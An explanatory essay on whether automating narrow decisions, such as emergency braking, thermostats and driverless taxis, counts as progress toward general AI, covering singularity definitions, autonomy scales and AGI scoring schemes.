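# Whether Automating Narrow Decisions Is Progress Toward General Machine Intelligence

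## Devices that decide, general intelligence and the singularity

Machines have taken over many decisions from people, usually one kind at a time. In most cars, a small computer decides many times a second whether to ease the brakes when a wheel is about to lock. A learning thermostat picks up a household's routine and heats the rooms to match. On stock exchanges, programs choose what to buy and sell faster than any trader could read the prices. These devices "decide" only in the sense that their output determines what happens next without anyone approving it first.

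Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, a popular essay on the future of AI, listed all three as achievements of "artificial narrow intelligence". Urban wrote that each new device of this sort adds "another brick onto the road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a machine with roughly the range of a human mind. Other writers think that improving a narrow device, such as a thermostat, leads only to better devices of the same kind.

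The two camps often argue about different things. How much a machine controls, how many kinds of task it can handle, and the runaway change that people call the singularity are three separate matters. The phrase "progress toward" also has at least four meanings.

### Narrow systems and general ones

A narrow system is a machine that can do only one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, until people rebuild or retrain it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) illustrate this with a self-driving car that cannot offer a legal chess move, even when its cameras register a chessboard held up in front of it. The best chess program, likewise, cannot find its way to city hall. A narrow system can still excel at its task, as the chess program does by beating every human player at chess.

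Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term by using it as the title of a book of research papers in 2005, and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel concedes that the field still has no agreed, precise definition of the term. He doubts that this matters much in practice, because biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a machine to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The engineers' association IEEE, in *Artificial general intelligence*, emphasizes transfer, the ability to apply what was learned in one domain to another without fresh training for each task. Some reject the notion altogether,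 including the psychologist Alison Gopnik in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She told the magazine that no general intelligence exists, natural or artificial, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict with each other.

Chatbots are hard to classify as narrow or general. Goertzel proposed calling the language models of mid-2023 "closed-scope", meaning that they were still narrow but had a wider scope than any single human mind, because they covered a large share of the tasks that people have written about on the internet. He was describing only that generation of models. Older devices such as brake controllers are clearly narrow, and the dispute is over whether building them helps anyone develop general intelligence.

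### What the singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than people drive change that people can no longer foresee. The main writers on the subject describe slightly different events, and the differences affect how a narrow device could relate to a singularity.

Most versions of the singularity argument rest on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.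 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument only requires it to be better at designing machines. A program that could do nothing but design computers and software, and did so better than any engineer, would also start the explosion. Such a program may not be possible, because designing a machine that thinks better than its designer might require most of what people mean by general intelligence. The argument also assumes that each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the process going. Still, the process depends on skill at designing machines, which a thermostat does not have.

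The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did most to spread the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces the word to a conversation with John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam had recorded, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, intelligence beyond the human level was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected more technical riches than society would ever properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that, unlike the one Good forecast, has not yet ended.

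Vinge named four routes:

- computers that "awake" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, amount to a superhuman intelligence;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, only the computer that wakes up is an AGI project in the usual sense. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and suspected it would be much easier because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He also believed that most people doing such work did not recognise it as Intelligence Amplification.

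If he is right, a narrow tool could bring the singularity closer without bringing AGI closer, by making its user more capable. Only some tools would do this. A program that lets a chemist search a million reactions adds to what the chemist can think about, whereas a thermostat makes a decision for its owner without making the owner more capable.

Vinge's essay mentions devices like thermostats as "embedded systems", the computers inside other machines. He wrote that if networks reached enough of them, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He did not explain how this would happen.

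J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, added control to the definition of the singularity. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), a short piece for the magazine The Futurist, he described it as the point where intelligences "significantly greater than our own" control so many of the processes essential to our lives that people cannot predict what happens next. This definition requires superior intelligence and unpredictability as well as control, which is where automation is plainly advancing. If narrow programs no more intelligent than today's came to run the power grid, the food supply and the banks, with results nobody could foresee, people might have gradually lost control of their affairs. That would not be a singularity as Hall, Good or Vinge defines it, because nothing in that world would be more intelligent than a person.

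Hall was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has yet another version of the singularity, in which machines smarter than people are a stage on the way. According to the publisher's summary of a later book by Kurzweil, AI will pass the human level by the end of this decade, and the singularity will come only around 2045, when people connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

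### The continuum claim and the reply to it

Kurzweil also gave the best-known statement of the view that narrow systems lead to general ones. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote at length, he predicted that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow". He expected that as engineers refined their methods, invented new algorithms and combined several methods in one design, AI applications would cover broader domains and perform more flexibly, until machines approached a problem in several ways, as people do. The prediction rests on what may be called the continuum claim, that narrow systems and general intelligence lie on one scale, so any improvement to a narrow system moves it toward general intelligence.

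Urban's remark about bricks is a stronger claim than Kurzweil's prediction, because it means that every new narrow device, even a thermostat, contributes to progress toward general intelligence. Kurzweil describes where the whole field is heading, and his prediction could come true because a few research groups set out to build broader systems while thousands of others kept improving brakes and spam filters.

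The opposing answer is that improving narrow systems does not lead toward general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the claim that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies she finds in AI research, her own field. Goertzel holds that building systems of broad scope is qualitatively different from building narrow ones, a claim he calls the "core AGI hypothesis". On his view, building thermostats is the wrong kind of work, though he reports that AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on whether the boundary is continuous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that generality comes in degrees but deny that the degrees fall along a single line, because an intelligent being can pursue many goals in many environments and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them all into one number. On their view, asking how far the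 work has progressed along one scale is therefore a mistake.

### Four senses of "progress toward"

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some is about what "progress toward" a goal means. The phrase can mean achieving part of the goal, getting closer to it, something that helps bring it about, or a sign that it is close. In everyday cases these usually occur together, so people don't bother to separate them, but it is easy to find cases where some occur without the others.

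Someone who has saved 2,000 of the 10,000 bricks needed for a house has made progress as part, because those bricks will be in the walls when the house is finished. But if the builder has no land and no hope of getting any, moving in is no closer, and the bricks don't show that the house will be finished soon. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a general machine would include today's narrow systems, or anything much like them, as components.

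If progress means getting nearer to a goal, it depends on how one measures distance. Mitchell repeats a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened a certain kind of optimism about AI to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey may well be nearer in metres, though a 20-metre tree covers only about one part in 19 million of the way. A taller tree would not help, because no amount of climbing leads to space flight, and anyone who wants to reach the moon has to come down and start on something else. The useful measure is how much remains to be done along a route that reaches the goal.

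There is no agreed measure of progress toward AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly straightforward to say what would count as achieving AGI, such as a robot that graduates from a university, but found measures of partial progress much more "controversial and problematic". The standard for intelligence also changes. People once considered mastery of chess a high point of intellect, but changed their minds after a machine mastered it.

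Work can help bring about a goal that it neither belongs to nor resembles, as lens-making did for medicine. Craftsmen in medieval Italy ground lenses so that people with failing eyesight could read. Centuries later, other craftsmen put lenses into microscopes, which made bacteria visible, and in the nineteenth century the study of bacteria led to the germ theory of disease. A spectacle-maker in 1300 had not covered any measurable part of the distance to that theory, and nobody watching him work could have foreseen it, but he still contributed to it. This is progress as cause, and it often takes hindsight to see. A narrow AI project might contribute to general machine intelligence in the same way, by producing a technique, a chip or a trained engineer that somebody later employs for another purpose.

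A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but it is neither part of the storm nor a cause of it. Pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. The reading is informative because the same drop in air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm. Vinge treated automation partly as this kind of evidence. He listed machines replacing people in higher and higher level jobs among the "symptoms" to expect as the singularity approached.

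A symptom is evidence of a coming singularity only if it is more likely to appear when one is coming than when one is not. This is a problem for Vinge's list of symptoms, because he also described a future without a singularity, in which people have very powerful hardware and superb signal processing but nothing ever "wakes up". Clever brakes and thermostats would be just as common in that future, so finding them in shops does little to show which future is coming. On his account, the two futures differ in whether engineers manage to automate the complex work of designing better hardware, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on. Without a singularity, they fail and computer performance levels off.

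Urban's few sentences on the subject shift between these senses. He calls the growing mass of narrow systems a "precursor" of a coming hurricane, which makes them a sign. He also calls them bricks in a road, which suggests both parts and progress toward a destination. He then borrows the writer Aaron Saenz's comparison of narrow systems to the amino acids from which life arose on the early Earth, which were both an ingredient of life and a cause of it. Any one of these claims could be true while the rest are false. For example, a thermostat might supply no component of a general machine, be no closer to one by any useful measure and be worthless as a sign of one, while the profit from it could still pay the salaries of people who go on to build one.

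## How much control a device can hold without being general

### What a person hands over

Someone who heats a room by hand does several jobs in turn. She notices that the room is cold, works out that the fire is burning low, decides to add a log, and puts one on. Automating the heating means giving some or all of these jobs to a machine.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned this kind of breakdown into a general method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model distinguishes four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information but leaves the choice of action to whoever hears it. An electric car window only carries out a choice that someone has already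 made.

To describe the degree, the model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had worked out earlier with William Verplank. At each level the machine does the following:

1. It gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
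7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It acts on its own, and the person has no say.

Control passes from the person to the machine between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if somebody agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless somebody objects in time. The scale does not measure how hard the decision is or how many different decisions the machine could make, so a device that does one very easy thing can reach level 10 if nobody can stop it.

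Most automatic devices in daily life sit in the upper half of the scale, although placing them takes some judgement.

| Device | What it senses | What it works out | What it does | Level | What stays with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | air temperature | whether the room is colder than the setting | turns the heating on or off | 8 | the setting |
| Automatic lift | buttons, its own position, anything blocking the doors | the order of stops | moves, stops, opens and shuts the doors | 7 | the destination |
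| Anti-lock brakes | the speed of each wheel | whether a wheel is about to lock | eases the brake pressure and restores it | 7 to 10 | when to brake and where to steer |
| Automatic emergency braking | the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast it is shrinking | whether a crash is imminent | applies the brakes | 6 or 7 | the rest of the driving |

Anti-lock brakes are hard to place on the scale because its top levels mix whether a person is told about an action with whether they can refuse it. The driver feels the pedal shudder, which suggests level 7, but usually cannot refuse the action, which suggests level 10. Giving a machine more control also does not always leave a person with less. A locked wheel slides straight ahead whichever way the driver turns it, so by taking over the brake pressure, the device lets the driver steer again.

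Devices of this kind are much older than computers. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021), a history for the Computer History Museum, describes the water clock that Ctesibius improved in Alexandria in the third century BCE. Historians often count its float valve, which resembles the one in a modern toilet, as the first feedback mechanism. Rising water lifts the float, which closes the inlet. The valve senses the water level and acts on it without anyone's approval, and its shape provides the only analysis it needs. Household devices became automatic much later. The first fully automatic toaster appeared in 1925, and owners of many earlier models had to switch them off by hand to keep the toast from burning. In the 1950s, sensors and control systems began to replace the factory workers who measured the temperature of molten steel or the acidity of a chemical bath.

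Float valves have had complete control over flows of water for more than two thousand years without becoming able to do anything else. Weber suggests that for many purposes, which human role a machine takes over matters more than how it does so. That is sensible advice for anyone worried about jobs or control, but it doesn't work for estimating a machine's intelligence, because a float valve and a trained engineer can fill the same role.

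### One decision, worked through

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and another car stands still 20 metres ahead. If nothing changes, the time to impact is the distance divided by the speed, 20/15, or about 1.3 seconds. To stop within the gap, the car must slow down at a rate of at least

v² / 2d = 15² / (2 × 20) ≈ 5.6 m/s²,

where v is the closing speed and d the distance. Good tyres on a dry road can manage about 8 m/s², so the crash is still avoidable. At 8 m/s² the car needs 14 metres to stop. The brakes must therefore come on within the next 6 metres, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds.

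A driver who takes one second to look up and reach the pedal will have 5 metres left. Stopping would then require a deceleration of 22.5 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can achieve. A level 5 system, which waits for approval, would spend all the available time waiting, so engineers let the machine act without approval.

The decision can be very simple. A program could calculate v²/2d many times a second and apply the brakes whenever the result rose above 5. Real systems do far more processing to recognise what is ahead, since a radar echo might come from a car or a metal sign, but the final choice need not be much more complex than this. The program then controls the full braking force of a vehicle weighing more than a tonne. If the car slows at 5.6 m/s², it stops about 2.7 seconds later. The closing speed is then zero, so the formula gives zero and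 the program takes no further action.

During those seconds the rule ignores why the other car has stopped, whether the lorry behind can stop too, and whether swerving would be better. It also ignores the state of the road unless an engineer has added that. On a wet surface where the tyres manage only 5 m/s², the car would still be moving at 5 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The crash would have a ninth of the energy it would have had without braking, but a rule that assumed a dry road would not have predicted it.

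The device also controls the brakes when it is wrong. In the trucking magazine Land Line, *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truck drivers have complained of systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. In 2023 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

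Governments are nevertheless making the device compulsory. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required emergency braking on all new cars for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. In the United States, NHTSA issued a standard in May 2024 that large manufacturers must meet by September 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

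On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the American deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported. The agency proposed the delay because its tests showed that current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade body, has also sued to block the standard, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. By the end of 2023, the 20 manufacturers that had promised to fit automatic emergency braking voluntarily already had it on at least 95% of their vehicles, according to the Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en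 2031*.

Braking automatically is harder at higher speeds partly because, by the formula, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop from 15 m/s but 64 metres from 27.7 m/s (62 mph). At the higher speed, the sensors must identify the obstacle more than three times as far away, with enough confidence to justify an emergency stop on a motorway. Engineers have spent years making this one decision more reliable, and all of that work has been on braking.

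### Driving as the test case

Driving involves thousands of different decisions, so it is a better test than braking of whether a machine can take over a whole human job without general intelligence. SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines the standard scale for how much of the driving a car does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car has a single assistance system, and a Level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one.

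Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 on SAE's scale because it intervenes for a moment and does not take over any continuing part of the driving. It rates 6 or 7 on the older ten-level scale. Both ratings are reasonable because SAE's levels measure how much of a job the machine has taken over, while the older scale measures how much say people keep in one decision.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the range of conditions in which the system can work. Engineers call this range the system's operational design domain, and define it by streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A Level 4 car should not drive outside its domain. By this standard, an automatic lift resembles a Level 4 vehicle whose domain is a vertical shaft. Lifts could run without attendants long before cars could run without drivers, largely because builders had kept everything else out of the shaft.

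Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the best-documented service. It grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day. But Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars now carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. By September the service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

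The area Waymo serves is still small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of the area served in each place, and twelve of these add up to a little under 4,000 square kilometres. Some of the figures are minimums, but the total is about 0.04% of the land area of the United States. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas. The percentage understates the service's reach, because many people live in these places, but it gives an idea of how far Level 4 is from Level 5.

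Driverless cars can still get help from people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that Waymo keeps human oversight at a distance and that a car may ask for assistance in unusual cases. San Francisco officials worry about cars that get stuck, and Liberal.gr says police or firefighters occasionally have to deal with them. A remote worker who tells a car that a lane is closed briefly takes over part of the analysis, one of the four functions, even if the car does all the steering. Ride counts don't show this help. If one ride in a hundred needed it, California's 51,000 rides a day would produce about 510 requests, and all of those rides would still count as driverless. The rate of requests would measure the cars' competence better than the number of rides.

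General-purpose AI is now also used to build these systems. In 2024 Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. They hoped that what Gemini had learned from text and pictures would help with situations that are rare on the road, though the model took a lot of computation to run and could not use the cars' laser and radar sensors. Here a general system helped build a narrow one, the reverse of what Urban's image of bricks suggests.

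### Whether slow progress in driving means that AGI is far off

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post from May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used driverless cars to argue that forecasts of AGI were too optimistic. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car, so AGI would take at least as long as driverless cars. He quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". That put AGI in 2049 at the earliest, and Brooks expected it much later because he thought driving set a very low bound. He had answered 2200 in a survey of 18 AI experts whose average answer was 2099.

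In the comments under the post, he restated the argument more abstractly, saying that the abilities of an AGI are a strict superset of the ability to drive, so the larger set cannot be complete before the smaller one. The logic is sound. If T(drive) is the year some machine can first drive wherever a person can, and T(AGI) is the year of the first AGI, then T(drive) cannot be later than T(AGI).

Urmson's forecast for driving may not limit the date of AGI, because machines could learn to drive anywhere in two ways. Specialists could solve driving by itself, or somebody could build an AGI, which would then be able to drive. T(drive) is the date of whichever comes first. Suppose that specialists working alone would need until 2055, and that an AGI appears in 2040. Driving is then solved in 2040, and the specialists' slow progress did not delay the AGI. Urmson had spent his career on specialised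 systems, and his 30 to 50 years looks like an estimate of how long that work would take. It limits the date of AGI only if he also considered and rejected the possibility that an AGI would come first, and in that case the argument is largely circular.

Urmson was also probably not forecasting when the technology would work. One of Brooks's readers quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years in which driverless cars would "phase in". Brooks replied that Urmson was clear that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. The reader's interpretation fits Urmson's words better, because phasing in describes how fast a product spreads. That depends on prices, laws and how long people keep their old cars, none of which limits what a machine in a laboratory can do.

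A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. Experts and executives badly underestimated how hard it would be to automate driving. Elon Musk predicted "complete autonomy" for Tesla cars by 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million cars on the road the next year with hardware reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis on the last day of 2020. People who misjudge one familiar task by years may well misjudge a much larger collection of tasks. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of AGI, but it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

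Events since 2019 have not settled the matter, because Brooks's argument is about Level 5 autonomy, which does not yet exist. Brooks set three conditions for a real autonomous taxi: no safety driver, passengers from the public who choose their destination and pay, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. No service met the first condition when he wrote. Waymo now meets all three, but only inside its service areas, and Brooks also insisted that a taxi should go anywhere that taxis go. He had said that early services would work in limited areas where a car could simply stop if it could not handle a situation, which describes the present fairly well.

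### Driving as a preview of AGI

Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision work on Tesla's driver-assistance system until 2022, drew a different lesson from the same industry. His January 2024 blog post, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, treated driving as an early and limited example of what AGI would be like. He took AGI to mean an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Driving is part of that work, and a machine was already doing it for paying passengers in San Francisco.

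Karpathy was interested in how cars had gradually taken over driving, beginning with functions such as keeping a set speed. About ten years passed between his first demonstration ride, which was nearly faultless, and a service that anyone could pay for. The service then spread city by city, removing the driver's job but creating others, such as remote support and fleet maintenance. He expected AGI to arrive gradually too.

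Karpathy's comparison can hold even if driving is not a step toward AGI. Driving could preview the arrival of AGI as the spread of railways previewed that of motorways, with similar delays and disputes, even though motorways are not made from railway parts. But driving may be a poor sample of economically valuable work, which would weaken the comparison. A driving error can kill a stranger within two seconds, each additional car costs money to build, and regulators can shut a service down. With a program that drafts contracts, somebody can correct errors before they do harm, and a company can copy the program to a million customers overnight. Such work could shift to machines much faster than driving did.

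Neither Brooks nor Karpathy offers a reason to think that a machine that can drive is close to being an AGI. Brooks treats driving as one of the things an AGI could do, and a machine can have that ability without having the others. He also wrote that a self-driving car does not need general human-level intelligence.

The reverse argument would work if driving everywhere required nearly everything that people mean by general intelligence, because a Level 5 car would then be nearly an AGI. A reader put this to Brooks, who replied that he was not sure, though he admitted that he might be too optimistic. The assumption has some merit, because a driver sometimes has to interpret a police officer's gestures, guess that a child will follow a ball into the road, or work out why everyone ahead is turning round, and no list of such cases is ever complete.

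Companies have found ways to carry passengers without solving all of that. They choose the streets, map them, let the car stop when its program finds no safe action, and keep people available to help. Brooks expected cities to alter their roads to suit the cars as well. Each of these measures simplifies the car's task, as the shaft does for the lift, so the car can have more control without handling more kinds of situation. A rising number of driverless rides is therefore weak evidence of generality, even if every ride goes perfectly. A service that worked in unfamiliar cities, without new maps or remote helpers, would be stronger evidence.

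### Rating autonomy and generality separately

A few recent frameworks score autonomy and generality separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each from 0 to 5. On their autonomy scale, a system at level 2 performs a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control, and a system at level 4 performs all its tasks alone in certain circumstances. On their generality scale, level 1 means a single speciality, level 2 a group of closely related tasks, level 3 several different domains, and level 5 every cognitive task that people can do. They also score "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter.

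| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The Waymo car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on generality. The car acts without waiting for anyone and can injure people, whereas the chatbot could discuss law, cookery and French grammar but only produced text for people to read. The scores are two researchers' judgements of four systems chosen as illustrations, so they show that one quality can be high where the other is low, but not how often the two go together.

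The autonomy score still depends partly on breadth. The lowest grade above zero is for a system that performs "a single automated task", and the next is for one that performs a range of them. An emergency brake would probably score 1, even though it brakes without anyone's approval. A scale like this understates how much control simple devices have, because a device that does only one thing without permission gets a low score however much depends on that one thing.

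AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, make it easier to see that people choose how much autonomy a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper describes one example agent handling the same request at five levels of autonomy, with the same underlying abilities at each level. The request is to help its user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. A developer could make such an agent ask for approval before every search, or let it work alone and hand over a finished report. Switching from the first to the second may take only a change of settings, which doesn't make the agent more general.

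*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar separation in probably the best-known scheme for grading progress toward AGI. It classifies systems by performance and generality, and rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous AI. In the paper's own example, a Level 5 self-driving car, able to go anywhere without human help, would still be a narrow AI, though a very good one. The paper adds that people might build an AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously.

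Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, and they expect full autonomy to become likely only with an AGI that outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. This can be reconciled with what they say about the car, because their example of full autonomy is a personal assistant, which might have to book a flight one day and handle a dispute with a landlord the next. Nobody can list such an assistant's tasks in advance or limit where it will meet them, so it is safe to leave alone only if it can cope with whatever turns up, including by recognising when to ask for help. An emergency brake does not need that range, because its designers settled what it would have to decide before they gave it control of the brakes.

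## What makes an intelligence general

Several researchers have expressed their idea of general intelligence as a formula or a score, so it is possible to check whether a machine's score rises when it gains one more narrow skill and nothing else about it changes. Under some definitions the score rises, under others it stays the same, and under one it can fall.

### Performance in every possible environment

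The broadest definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who condensed about 70 published definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) states this definition mathematically.

An agent here is anything that acts. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. A chess opponent is an environment, and so is a room that needs heating. The agent's score is

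Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
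- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The set E is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 are supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

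Every weight is above zero, so one more narrow skill always raises this score, provided the agent gets no worse at anything else. In that sense, the continuum claim is true by definition under this measure. But the score can't rise by more than the weight of the environment in which the agent improves. If the shortest description of chess and a good opponent took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). An environment that takes ten bits to describe could add up to 1/1,024.

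Legg and Hutter therefore give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, repeats the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. This program would lose every game of chess, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

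The score gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, regardless of how hard or useful the task is. An idealised room that warms up when the heater is on and cools when it is off can be described by a much shorter program than chess can. Learning to heat the room would therefore add far more to the score than mastering chess, though few people would rank those intellectual achievements that way.

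No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is no particular reason to give simple environments more weight, and the environments that matter to people may not be the simple ones.

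### Grades and percentages

Most attempts to measure progress toward AGI use people as the standard. The levels-of-AGI scheme of Morris and colleagues has five grades above "no AI":

| Grade | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
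| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than every person |

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper, classifies AI systems as narrow or general and grades their performance. It lists Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one. To earn a given grade as a general system, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A better chess program can therefore earn a higher narrow grade, but it doesn't qualify for a general one.

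One more skill can therefore change a general grade only if it takes the system past the threshold for "most" tasks. Suppose the list had 100 tasks and "most" meant more than half. A system competent at 50 of them would fall short, and competence at one more would promote it, even if that task was no more important than the others. Each earlier skill would have counted toward the promotion without changing the grade itself. The scheme does not fix the list of tasks, so nobody can count how many are left.

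*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives partial credit instead. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results. The ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper scores two of OpenAI's language models:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
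|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Under this scheme, a narrow skill raises the score if it is on the list. Speech recognition is worth 4%, so a program that transcribed speech perfectly and did nothing else would be 4% of the way to AGI. Chess and braking earn nothing because they are not on the list, which also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

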